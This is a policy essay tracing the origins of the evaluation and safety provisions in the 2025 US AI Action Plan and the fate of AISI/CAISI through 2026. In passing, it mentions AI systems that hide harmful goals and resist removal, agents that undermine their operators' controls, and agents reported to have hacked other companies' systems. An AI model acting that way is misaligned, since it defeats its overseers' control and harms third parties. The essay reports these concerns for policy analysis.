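Inherited programmes did not survive automatically in 2025. ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* explains that new administrations usually pause most of their predecessor's work for review, and that Trump formalised this with a freeze on new regulations. ARI expected some work under Biden's order to survive unless the new administration specifically objected, but thought other parts were more vulnerable.

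For example, Commerce had already proposed a detailed rule requiring regular reports from AI companies, but WilmerHale saw no sign in April 2025 that the administration would complete it. OSTP was also much smaller than it had been under Biden. Officials who supported an inherited programme could not assume that it, or their jobs, would last.

The NSM is a better test because its tasks all came from the same president on the same day. Biden had also told AISI to consider privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression when testing models, and to advise developers on preventing the use of models to harass or impersonate people. Shaw correctly predicted that the Trump administration would reject the emphasis on bias. AISI had a mandate for both this work and weapons testing, but the White House kept only weapons testing in its plan.

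The plan's treatment of autonomy is more surprising. Biden wanted AISI to test whether frontier models could carry out malicious acts on their own, but the plan has CAISI look for "malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI systems. From continuity alone, one would expect the plan to include voluntary tests of American models too, since AISI already had instructions to run them. Those instructions were not enough to keep the tests in, perhaps because OSTP wanted to save space, or because talk of machines escaping control sounded too much like the AI safety movement.

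Immigration fits this explanation even less well. Biden had called making it easier for highly skilled foreigners to enter and work in the United States a national security priority, and had given several agencies tasks to that end. Google asked the Trump administration to use existing powers to recruit foreign AI specialists. Yet the plan doesn't include such a measure, presumably because it conflicted with the administration's politics. Existing programmes and company support made a measure easy to include, but White House officials still had to find it acceptable.

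### Who persuaded the agencies

Even if an item is in the plan only because it continues an existing mandate, someone had to create that mandate. If safety groups persuaded Biden's officials to write the testing tasks in 2023 and 2024, those groups could deserve credit for a provision in Trump's plan without having persuaded anyone in his administration.

The memorandum's content partly supports this idea. Biden's list of dangers included a model that automates the development of other dangerous models. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks by themselves, raised a similar worry near the top of its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025). It warned that systems were getting better at AI research, and that the resulting feedback loop could be "very destabilizing". This was a common concern among safety researchers, so their ideas had probably reached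 some of the people who drafted the NSM.

Shared concerns do not prove influence, though. According to Shaw, Biden's officials said their inspiration came from American efforts to compete with the Soviet Union in nuclear and space technology. The Energy Department also had its own reason to test models for nuclear risks, since the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had given the government duties to protect nuclear secrets. It would probably have wanted to know whether a chatbot could reveal such secrets even if no safety group had existed. The case for earlier advocacy is stronger for the tests of autonomous behaviour, which were not part of any agency's traditional work, but the plan dropped those tests for American models.

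For a donor, the difference is mainly about timing. If earlier advocacy created the mandates, money spent in 2023 may have influenced the 2025 plan more than money spent on comments in 2025.

### Whether Anthropic counts as industry

Much of the case for company influence depends on Anthropic, because its comment is the closest to the plan's provisions on testing and security. But Anthropic is an unusual company, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees with AI safety as a central purpose, and it has kept close links with the wider safety community. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended Anthropic's comment as a guide to its policy team's priorities. ARI's comment cited an Anthropic essay on regulation as evidence of danger, and Anthropic cited the same essay in its own comment, submitted nine days before the deadline.

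Anthropic's requests also overlap with those of safety groups. METR asked the government to work with companies on leading developers' information security and internal controls, and to lead the creation of standards for when and how developers should measure their systems. Anthropic made similar proposals on laboratory security and evaluations, but the two organisations emphasised different dangers. METR warned that AI systems could plausibly develop harmful goals, hide them and resist attempts to remove them. Anthropic wrote mostly about theft, foreign rivals and misuse, although its proposed study of highly agentic models touched on the same problem of control.

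Anthropic also had commercial interests. It wanted agencies to buy much more AI, and it asked for procurement rules that would reward suppliers with better security, which could favour a company that had already invested in security. Sincere concern about safety and the desire to sell Claude to the government would have led to some of the same requests, so the comment alone is not enough to distinguish the two motives.

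The administration later treated Anthropic differently from its competitors. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* summed up the June 2026 memorandum's message to the AI industry as "Uncle Sam wants you — unless you're Anthropic", although the NSA was using the company's Claude Mythos model. That dispute happened too late to show how OSTP regarded the company's comment in the spring of 2025.

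A cautious approach is to count only requests that other companies also made. These include a federal partner for testing, cooperation against security threats and continued research on how to evaluate models. They help explain why the administration kept AISI, but they are too general to account for the particular tasks AISI received. Only Anthropic, of the four companies compared here, made the more detailed request for NIST security standards for AI computing clusters. If OSTP took that idea from a comment, an AI company and the safety community may share the credit.

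## What evidence could tell the explanations apart

Each of the four explanations predicts much of what the AI Action Plan contains. Safety groups, AI companies and Biden's officials had all wanted the government to test frontier models, so the inclusion of testing in the plan is weak evidence of who put it there. Better evidence would be something that only one explanation predicts.

Political scientists face the same problem when they study lobbying. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) distinguishes three methods: tracing the steps from a group's request to the final decision, asking participants and observers who had influence, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. Comparing a public comment with the plan uses the last method, known as preference attainment.

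Methods of measuring influence can give conflicting answers. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) studied 312 organisations and other stakeholders in Swiss energy policy. Those with larger political budgets tended to see themselves, and be seen by others, as more influential, but they got less of what they had asked for. This last measure, preference attainment, differs from the other two in not requiring a causal link. An organisation can get everything it wanted without having influenced the decision, or lose and still have prevented a worse outcome.

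### Why a match proves little

IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from organisations' comments, which is about 53 for each of the plan's roughly 90 actions, or 46 for each of its 103 printed bullets. The ratio is similar for the safety items, with about 50 recommendations on evidence of risks for each provision on evaluation, interpretability and related research, and about 60 on security for each security provision. These averages are rough because many requests, such as those on copyright, match nothing in the plan, while others repeat the same few ideas.

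With so many requests, most actions would match at least one even if nobody at OSTP had read the comments. If each of the 721 organisations independently had a one in 200 chance of asking for something that resembled a particular action, the chance that at least one would do so is about 97%.

Matches could also arise because commenters and the officials who received their comments did not choose independently. Both had read the same executive orders and news about AI, so they could propose the same thing without one influencing the other.

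Officials also change texts for reasons unrelated to comments. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examined 12,243 proposed obligations in Environmental Protection Agency rules, of which commenters addressed only 684. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, but it also revised 51.5% of the rest, nearly all of which had drawn no comment. Within a single set of rules, the paper found no statistically clear link between comments and revisions. Fan and Yao suggest that review by the White House budget office, second thoughts inside the agency, deadlines and lawsuits may explain most of the changes. The plan faced different pressures, but it also went through months of internal revision.

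### A worked example

Bayes' rule, from probability theory, determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) explains how to apply it to a single political decision. The method starts with the odds of one explanation against a rival and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true divided by its probability if the rival is true.

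Suppose, using made-up numbers, that before anyone compares texts there is a 30% chance that a particular safety group influenced a particular item in the plan. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The group's comment includes a general request that resembles the item, such as support for AI evaluations. A match like this might be 95% likely if the group had influence and 80% likely even if it had none, because so many others were asking for the same thing. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.19, which raises the odds to about 0.51 and the chance of influence to only about 34%.

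Now suppose the comment and the item share a distinctive detail. Such a match might be 40% likely if the comment influenced the item, since drafters often change the details of ideas they borrow, and 5% likely if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 8, which raises the odds of influence to 3.4 to 1, or a chance of about 77%.

The table repeats the calculation for people who start with different beliefs.

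| Starting chance of influence | After a general match | After a distinctive match | After finding no distinctive match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 47% | 7% |
| 30% | 34% | 77% | 21% |
| 50% | 54% | 89% | 39% |

Finding a general match barely changes anyone's estimate, but finding none would cut a 30% chance to about 10%. A distinctive match shifts everyone's estimate a lot but does not settle the matter. Fairfield and Charman suggest reserving "decisive" for likelihood ratios of about 1,000.

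The 5% figure depends heavily on the rival explanation. In Fairfield and Charman's example, a murder suspect's glove at the crime scene is strong evidence of guilt if the only other possible culprit is a stranger, but much weaker if it is a bitter ex-spouse with access to the suspect's belongings. Similarly, if a distinctive detail came from a government document that both the safety group and Dean Ball had read, the match might be as likely without the group's influence as with it. The chance of influence would then stay at 30%.

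They therefore advise comparing specific rival explanations and treating mixtures of them as separate possibilities. For one item in the plan, the explanations might be that a group supplied the idea, that the group improved an idea officials already had, or that the group changed nothing.

A weakness of the method, which Fairfield and Charman acknowledge, is that the probabilities are partly arbitrary. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, still welcomes this kind of analysis because it makes explicit the judgements researchers have to make anyway. A reader who thinks a distinctive match was 20% likely without influence can redo the calculation and get 46% instead of 77%.

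Four kinds of evidence could change these probabilities for each group of safety provisions: a distinctive detail, an earlier official source, the timing, and support from people with other motives.

### Distinctive details

A useful detail is one that few people would have come up with independently, such as an exact number, an unusual division of work between agencies or a copied mistake. The division of work in FAS's proposal for explainability research is a moderately good example, although DARPA was an obvious choice because of its earlier programme.

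A shared detail can show that an idea probably passed from one document to the other, or that it reached both from a third, but not how it got there. Ball might have read the comment or heard the same proposal at a meeting. A shared detail also can't show that the item would have been missing without that source, since an official who has already decided to fund a programme may still borrow a good design for it.

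The absence of a shared detail is weaker evidence. The plan's bullets are short, and agencies may have removed distinctive wording during clearance.

Anyone who checks enough texts will also find some matches by chance. If distinctive details match by chance 5% of the time, a comment with a detailed proposal on each of the 26 safety provisions would produce 1.3 false matches on average, so when a group announces one striking resemblance, it may be a coincidence.

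### Earlier official sources

If Biden's orders or Trump's own earlier policies already included an item, nobody outside the government needed to supply the idea in 2025. Such a precedent is the best evidence against a claim that a comment was the source. But it doesn't show that the Trump administration would have kept the item, since it dropped much of Biden's programme. It also doesn't show who first suggested the idea to the officials who wrote the earlier document.

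The effect of asking officials to keep a programme depends on what would have happened if no one had intervened. Researchers call this the reversion point, and *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that taking it into account changes assessments of a group's success. A group that defended a programme close to cancellation may have gained much more than one that defended a secure programme, even if the resulting bullet in the plan was the same.

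### Timing against the April draft

Ball's first draft could separate some of the explanations quite well if OSTP published it. A provision in that draft cannot have originated in lobbying in June, and one added later is less likely to have come straight from the notes he made in February. For now, outsiders must rely on Ball's memory of the draft.

Even a complete set of dates would show only that influence was possible. The most important persuasion may also have happened long before the drafting. Dür imagines a researcher who sees a European law pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups were ineffective, when they had already shaped the proposal. Similarly, a safety researcher who had convinced Ball of something in 2024 would not have needed to lobby him about it in 2025.

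### Supporters with other motives

If AI companies, agencies or members of Congress wanted an item for their own reasons, it would have been more likely to appear in the plan even without safety groups. Their support therefore bears directly on how much difference the safety groups made. But it does not show that the supporters pressed for the item or that officials listened to them, since a company can easily support something in public without pressing for it.

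An industry's silence about a provision is also weak evidence that it had no influence on it. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) used a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. The leaders' perceptions may be wrong, but officials can plausibly favour an important industry without being asked.

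Supporters may also have influenced each other. Beyeler points out in *Issue Campaigns, Coalitions, Movements* that one group's influence often depends on what other groups do, and that their collaboration is often not obvious. If a safety group persuaded an agency to ask for a provision, the agency's request would be part of the group's influence, not a rival explanation.

The case that an item came from a safety group is strongest when the item shares a detail with the group's proposal, no earlier official document or article by Ball contains that detail, and nobody powerful had another reason to want the item. These conditions overlap. For example, an earlier official source also makes the shared detail less distinctive, so it should not count twice against the group.

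### Causing an item and making a difference

The word "influence" has at least two meanings. Dür cites a definition under which an actor has influence if its preferences help cause the outcome. Oeri and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Dahl's stricter definition of power as the ability to get someone to do what they would not otherwise do. If Ball copied a bullet from a comment but would otherwise have written a similar one himself, the comment had influence in the first sense but almost none in the second.

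A donor who wants to know whether money was well spent needs to measure influence in the second sense, often called counterfactual influence. Suppose, again for illustration, that an item had a 70% chance of appearing in the plan without advocates and a 90% chance with them. The advocates then added 20 percentage points, however closely the text follows their comment. If the process ran 100 times with the advocates involved, the item would appear 90 times. In 70 of those it would have appeared anyway, assuming their involvement never kept it out. So if the item is in the plan, the chance that it depended on the advocates is 20 in 90, or about 22%.

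Advocacy could help an unpopular idea just as much but succeed much less often. If advocates raised the idea's chance of adoption from 5% to 25%, they would also add 20 percentage points, but they would fail three times out of four. A funder who looks only at successes would reward the first group and stop funding the second.

Advocates can also affect how strong a provision is. For instance, someone who persuaded officials to add enforcement to DNA synthesis screening could deserve credit even if some form of screening was certain to be included.

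### Shared credit

An outcome is overdetermined when it had several causes, each of which would have been enough by itself. If an agency, an AI company and a safety group could each have got an item into the plan alone, removing any one of them would have left the item in place. Each made no difference when measured separately, although the item might have disappeared if all three had been absent.

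The opposite happens when an item needs several parties. It may need a group to supply the idea, the drafter to accept it and an agency to consent. Each can then truthfully claim that the item would have been lost without them.

The next table shows milder versions of both cases, with two groups and invented chances that an item appears.

| | Neither group acts | Only one acts | Both act | Each group's own difference | Their joint difference |
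|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is nearly enough | 20% | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 70 points |
| Both are necessary | 10% | 10% | 70% | 60 points | 60 points |

In the first case, the groups' separate contributions add up to 20 points, far less than the 70 they produced together. In the second, they add up to 120 points, twice the joint effect. A funder who added up honest claims could therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate what the whole field had achieved.

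An article on evaluating advocacy in Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation, even though many claim to have been decisive. It compares the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions, which were both large, long and well funded, and used similar strategies. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. The difference may have been mostly luck. The article advises funders to judge a whole collection of grants over many years, and the long-term abilities of the organisations they support, instead of assigning credit for one result.

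### Biases in the record

The people best placed to know what happened often have reasons to misreport it. Dür notes that associations may exaggerate their influence to impress members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Safety groups had reasons to do both in 2025. They needed donations, but because the administration was hostile to AI safety, publicly claiming credit could have embarrassed the officials who had helped them. Groups whose requests failed also had less reason to write about the plan, so published claims will overrepresent successes.

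Officials tend to insist that they made their own decisions. People also misremember, linking events into a neat story when they were not connected at the time. Dür also warns against relying on whichever witnesses are easiest to reach, which for the AI Action Plan means Ball.

Fairfield and Charman recommend treating testimony as the fact that a person said something, then asking how likely that person was to say it under each explanation. When a group claims credit in an appeal for donations, the claim is weak evidence, since the group might well have made it anyway. Ball's remark that some comments were extremely useful is slightly stronger evidence, because officials usually prefer to deny outside influence, though he may only have been polite. His admission that the plan said little about AI governance, one of his main subjects, is more convincing because it made his influence look smaller.

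Private conversations, such as those IAPS reports having had about data-centre security, bias the record in the other direction. Process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because researchers who demand proof of every step will miss influence that left no documents. Comparing requests with outcomes tends to overestimate it, since coincidental matches are counted as influence. Dür suggests combining the two methods, although he admits that they may disagree.

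The documents that would help most are Ball's February notes, the April draft, the agencies' clearance comments and a list of his meetings with outside groups. A researcher could use them to see when each safety item entered the text and who had spoken to Ball just before. They would not show what he would have written if nobody had spoken to him.

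## Where the model evaluation provisions came from

Nine of the plan's 26 safety provisions concern evaluation, and six of those nine assign work to CAISI. In February 2025, CAISI, then called AISI, looked likely to lose most of its staff. If that had happened, OSTP would have had to drop most of the evaluation provisions or find another agency for them. Explaining where they came from therefore largely means explaining why CAISI was still open when the plan came out.

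### What the provisions ask for

The White House divided the provisions between two pillars. The five in Pillar I would make evaluation a routine part of using AI. NIST, including CAISI, would publish guidelines so that federal agencies could test AI systems for their own work "and for compliance with existing law". CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund testbeds where researchers could test new systems and "translate them to the market", in fields such as farming, transport and health care. The Commerce Department would convene the NIST AI Consortium, a body of outside organisations, to work on measurement techniques that "promote the development of AI". The fifth provision would support the underlying science of measuring models.

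The four evaluation provisions in Pillar III are about national security. CAISI would lead tests of frontier models, with the developers' cooperation, for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors (hidden ways to control or break into a system) and compare American and foreign capabilities. It would also work with other agencies to build and update national security evaluations. Several agencies would recruit leading researchers so that the government "can continue to offer cutting-edge evaluations". The word "continue" implies that the government was already doing this work.

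The plan's section on free speech also calls for CAISI to study whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". This task is not counted among the 26 because it has little to do with severe risks.

### What AISI had already built

The Biden administration announced AISI at a summit on AI safety in Britain in late 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. That November it set up the TRAINS Taskforce, which brought together experts from several agencies to test models for national security risks. The taskforce outlasted the change of president. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said that evaluators across government regularly gave feedback through it.

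The consortium also predated the plan. According to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, it launched in February 2024 and had more than 200 members, including companies, trade groups and civil society organisations. It was then called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) Consortium, and the plan's name for it leaves out the word "safety".

The plan's testbeds go back to President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to work with the Energy Department and the NSF on making testbeds available. The plan also assigns its testbeds to Energy and the NSF. The order's testbeds were meant to support safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the plan's are also meant to help bring products to market.

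### The threat in early 2025

NIST and AISI had both lost their directors by the time the cuts became public. NIST's director left at the start of 2025, and AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. On 19 February, Axios's *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, Axios's sources were preparing for 497 job cuts, about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

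American agencies typically keep new staff on probation for a year. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that AISI was so new that most of its staff were still on probation, and he thought the cuts might be fatal to it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported only that AISI staff "could also face cuts", and its sources said officials had not yet decided how many people to dismiss. According to the article, the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies would probably lose between three fifths and two thirds of their staff.

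These reports suggest that AISI was in danger mainly because it was new. The administration was cutting costs by dismissing probationary staff across the government, regardless of what their offices did. Many Republicans disliked AISI's work on safety, but neither report describes an official targeting the office for that reason.

The institute's defenders responded within two days. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe, the director of the Center for AI Policy, called the cuts an alarming threat to the development of responsible AI. He told Meyer that they would deprive the country of its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called them "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that closing the institute would do nothing to make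 American companies more competitive. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) argued that the layoffs would probably delay Trump's own AI goals.

On 10 March, eight organisations wrote to Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary. ARI and the Center for AI Policy signed, but the other six were technology trade associations and industry-friendly policy groups. The letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), pointed out that NIST's AI work had begun under Trump. It accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach" and warned against downsizing NIST. It did not mention AISI, perhaps because the signatories thought a request to protect NIST's AI work in general was more likely to succeed than one to protect an office with "safety" in its name.

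The campaign continued in Congress in May, when Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025) asked the House to give NIST the additional $47.7 million the agency had requested for AI research, standards and testing. According to the letter, existing law allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million a year on AISI. Because the law only permitted NIST to run the institute, Lutnick could probably have closed it without asking Congress.

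### How AISI became CAISI

Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. AISI's standards and tests were voluntary, so it had never had the power to limit them.

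Much of the mission that the same statement gave CAISI had already been AISI's. CAISI would be the industry's primary point of contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. Biden's 2024 memorandum had given AISI nearly the same three tasks. CAISI would also write voluntary guidelines on security and coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, as AISI had done.

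Other parts were new. CAISI would study adversaries' AI systems and oppose foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Its own tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This focus largely excluded dangers that researchers expect but cannot yet demonstrate, including loss of human control.

People who followed the institute disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Carson's view that the core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. Carson's reading is more useful for explaining where the plan's provisions came from, because the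 testing work they rely on had survived, but Carvao has a good point about which risks the office would look for.

### Wording shared with the Commerce Department

The plan's provision on adversaries' AI systems nearly copies Lutnick's statement, or the statement nearly copies the draft plan. Both have CAISI assess "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence arising from" the use of such systems, and both mention backdoors and malicious behaviour. Both also call for assessments of American and adversary capabilities, "the adoption of foreign AI systems, and the state of international AI competition". The plan adds a reference to critical infrastructure and omits the word "covert".

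None of the public comments discussed earlier matches the wording of an evaluation provision this closely. Two authors are very unlikely to write these phrases independently, so one text is almost certainly the source of the other's wording, or both have a common source.

Lutnick's statement appeared seven weeks before the plan, but Dean Ball had finished his first draft about a month before the statement, and the Commerce Department saw nearly all of the plan during clearance. Commerce officials may have given Ball the language or taken it from his draft, and the dates don't show which. In either case, the final wording probably came from inside the government.

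The idea could still have come from outside. In March, ARI had asked for AISI to evaluate foreign models, and Anthropic had told OSTP about its tests of DeepSeek's R1. But R1 had attracted a lot of attention when it came out in January, and officials worried about China would not have needed to read a comment to think that someone should examine it.

The provision on testing American frontier models resembles the June statement less closely. The plan covers nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons, which the statement does not list. Its explanation also refers twice to risks "in the near future", whereas Lutnick emphasized what CAISI could demonstrate. This fits Ball's later account that he wrote partly for officials who would take powerful AI more seriously than their colleagues did in 2025.

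### Which provisions were new

| Provision | Nearest earlier source | Main change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for agencies | NIST's red-teaming guidelines under Executive Order 14110 | Written for agencies testing their own systems |
| Science of evaluation | AISI's original work; a House bill of 2024 | Little |
| Meetings twice a year | None identified | The regular meetings themselves |
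| Testbeds | Executive Order 14110 | More emphasis on commercial use |
| NIST AI Consortium | AISI Consortium, February 2024 | The name |
| Tests of frontier models | AISI's agreements of 2024; Biden's memorandum | No test of whether American models act maliciously on their own |
| Assessment of adversaries' systems | Commerce's statement of June 2025 | Most of the content |
| Recruitment of researchers | Hiring drive under Executive Order 14110; Ball's essay of November 2024 | Focus on leading AI researchers |
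| National security evaluations | TRAINS Taskforce; Biden's memorandum | Little |

The study of Chinese models' political bias, which is not one of the 26, was also new. The administration's rivalry with China and its complaints about ideological bias in AI are enough to explain it.

Seven of the nine provisions have a precedent from the Biden years, so an outside group could have helped to preserve that work or improve the details in 2025, but could hardly have introduced the ideas. Of the two new provisions, the twice-yearly meetings are minor, and anyone might have proposed them. The assessment of adversaries' systems is the only substantial new provision, and the closest text to it is the Commerce Department's.

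Recruitment has an official precedent too, but Ball's own earlier proposal is the simplest explanation for the emphasis on leading researchers.

### Whether the office would have survived anyway

Lutnick supported NIST's AI work before anyone outside the government had to defend it. At his confirmation hearing in late January, he called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and recommended a light-touch approach based on voluntary standards, which had worked in cybersecurity. That approach would give an office like AISI plenty to do. Axios' *Commerce pick Lutnick gets tech nonprofit backing* (2025) reports that several groups that said they prioritised safe AI then endorsed his nomination in a letter, citing his support for setting standards at NIST among their reasons. They may have seen him as an ally because of the position he had already taken.

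The institute also had allies in Congress and outside it. In April 2024 more than 80 organisations asked for full funding of NIST's AI work, in a letter that the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced. Separately, more than 45 organisations supported a Senate bill to make AISI permanent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* lists six sponsors, three from each party. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved a similar bill that year, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Neither bill became law, but a Republican secretary who wanted to keep the office could point to Republicans in Congress who had supported it.

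None of this guaranteed the institute's survival. Lutnick had praised NIST, but he could have kept its AI work and still let AISI disappear. He took over the department the same week the cuts became public, when the president's cost-cutters had great freedom. Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) reports that the administration had both dismissed and rehired federal employees by 10 March, so some of the cuts were reversible and a well-timed complaint could have had an effect.

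But the safety groups were a small part of the opposition. Even if ARI and the Center for AI Policy had refused to sign the March letter, Lutnick would still have heard from six other organisations, most of which represented companies he wanted to help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were separately telling OSTP that they wanted a federal partner for testing. Industry support alone was probably enough to preserve some version of the office. If industry had also stayed silent, its survival would have been much less certain.

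ARI's explanation is similar. When the new name became public, Carson attributed the institute's continuation to "bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups, and the public". He claimed no special role for ARI, although an advocacy group with donors to please had good reason to claim one.

Safety groups may have contributed more by helping to build this coalition. ARI and the Center for AI Safety led the letter of April 2024 along with the Federation of American Scientists, Public Knowledge and BSA. Companies and senators were therefore already used to defending NIST's AI work when the layoffs threatened it. But that earlier campaign had little success in securing funding. Public Knowledge noted that Congress had cut NIST's budget by more than 10% for 2024 and kept the cut for 2025.

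Closing AISI would not have ended government testing. The Energy Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) had their own testing duties under Biden's memorandum, and OSTP could have built the Pillar III provisions around them. But the government would have lost its civilian point of contact for companies and the office most likely to publish its findings.

### CAISI after the plan

CAISI began carrying out the new provision within months. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that covered their security weaknesses and their repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives.

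In January 2026 a subcommittee of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee held a hearing on the plan, with OSTP director Michael Kratsios as the only listed witness. The hearing was meant to prepare new legislation, including a renewal of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the law under which NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework. The hearing charter says that the plan's evaluation provisions align with Lutnick's June statement and the committee's 2024 bill. It treats CAISI as an accepted part of the government and does not suggest that Congress reconsider it.

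By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that companies had not yet released. NIST said that developers often provided versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do. CAISI had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that allowed testing in classified settings. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the plan. Musk's companies had stayed out when the office, then called AISI, first sought help from industry under Biden. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) also mentions work on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, and with the nonprofit OpenMined.

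By then the office was in political trouble. In April the White House had removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May officials had the announcement of the new agreements removed from the department's website. In June they told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The instruction came from officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, while agencies were implementing Executive Order 14409.

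That order created a classified process, separate from CAISI, for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The Journal's sources said that some officials were upset with Cairncross and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Trump's national security memorandum of the same month also left CAISI out. The administration completed its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

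Officials also relied little on CAISI in their most important decision about a model. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the administration restricted access to it. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the test results apparently had little influence. The article argues for a stronger CAISI, and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, but the article's account of CAISI's weakness agrees with the Journal's.

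CAISI was also short of money. Congress gave it $10 million for the year, the same amount the law had allowed AISI before the plan gave the office its new tasks. A loan from a government technology fund raised the total to about $15 million. Britain's equivalent institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. CAISI did keep some respected experts, including Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the office a permanent legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million.

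The office changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". None of the four men Trump chose to lead his new Super Intelligence Force came from the Commerce Department, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI had no permanent director and that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared this would politicise the center's findings, while others hoped it would bring influence and money.

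CAISSI continued to produce technical work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale AI developed the set with CAISSI and tested about 30 models, which often answered questions they had identified as having possible harmful uses. The partnership dates from February 2025, when AISI was facing the layoffs and Ball had not yet joined OSTP, so it cannot have come from the plan.

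The plan gave CAISI a part in preparing for AI incidents. CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later wrote ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST presented the practices as progress on that part of the plan. The plan did not ask CAISI to look for this kind of agent behaviour in American models, but by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

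### Who wanted the testing

The disputes of 2026 show the testing programme's supporters more clearly than the plan does. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security concerns. OpenAI spoke to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power and publicly asked for it to have more resources. David Sacks, one of the three officials responsible for the plan, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whoever was in charge of it. They mainly disagreed about how much testing to do and who should control it.

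The same people may not have held these positions in 2025. Models became much better at cyberattacks in the meantime, and officials who wanted tests after seeing Anthropic's Mythos might not have cared a year earlier. Still, OpenAI had asked for a federal testing partner in March 2025, and Lutnick had given CAISI that job before the plan came out, each for their own reasons.

Safety groups more plausibly influenced the form the testing took. They had argued for a civilian institute with its own experts and secure funding, while companies alone might have settled for a single contact in government. The administration kept the civilian office in 2025, but in 2026 it stopped the office's public reports and gave the NSA the power to decide which models to cover.

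## Where the biosecurity provisions came from

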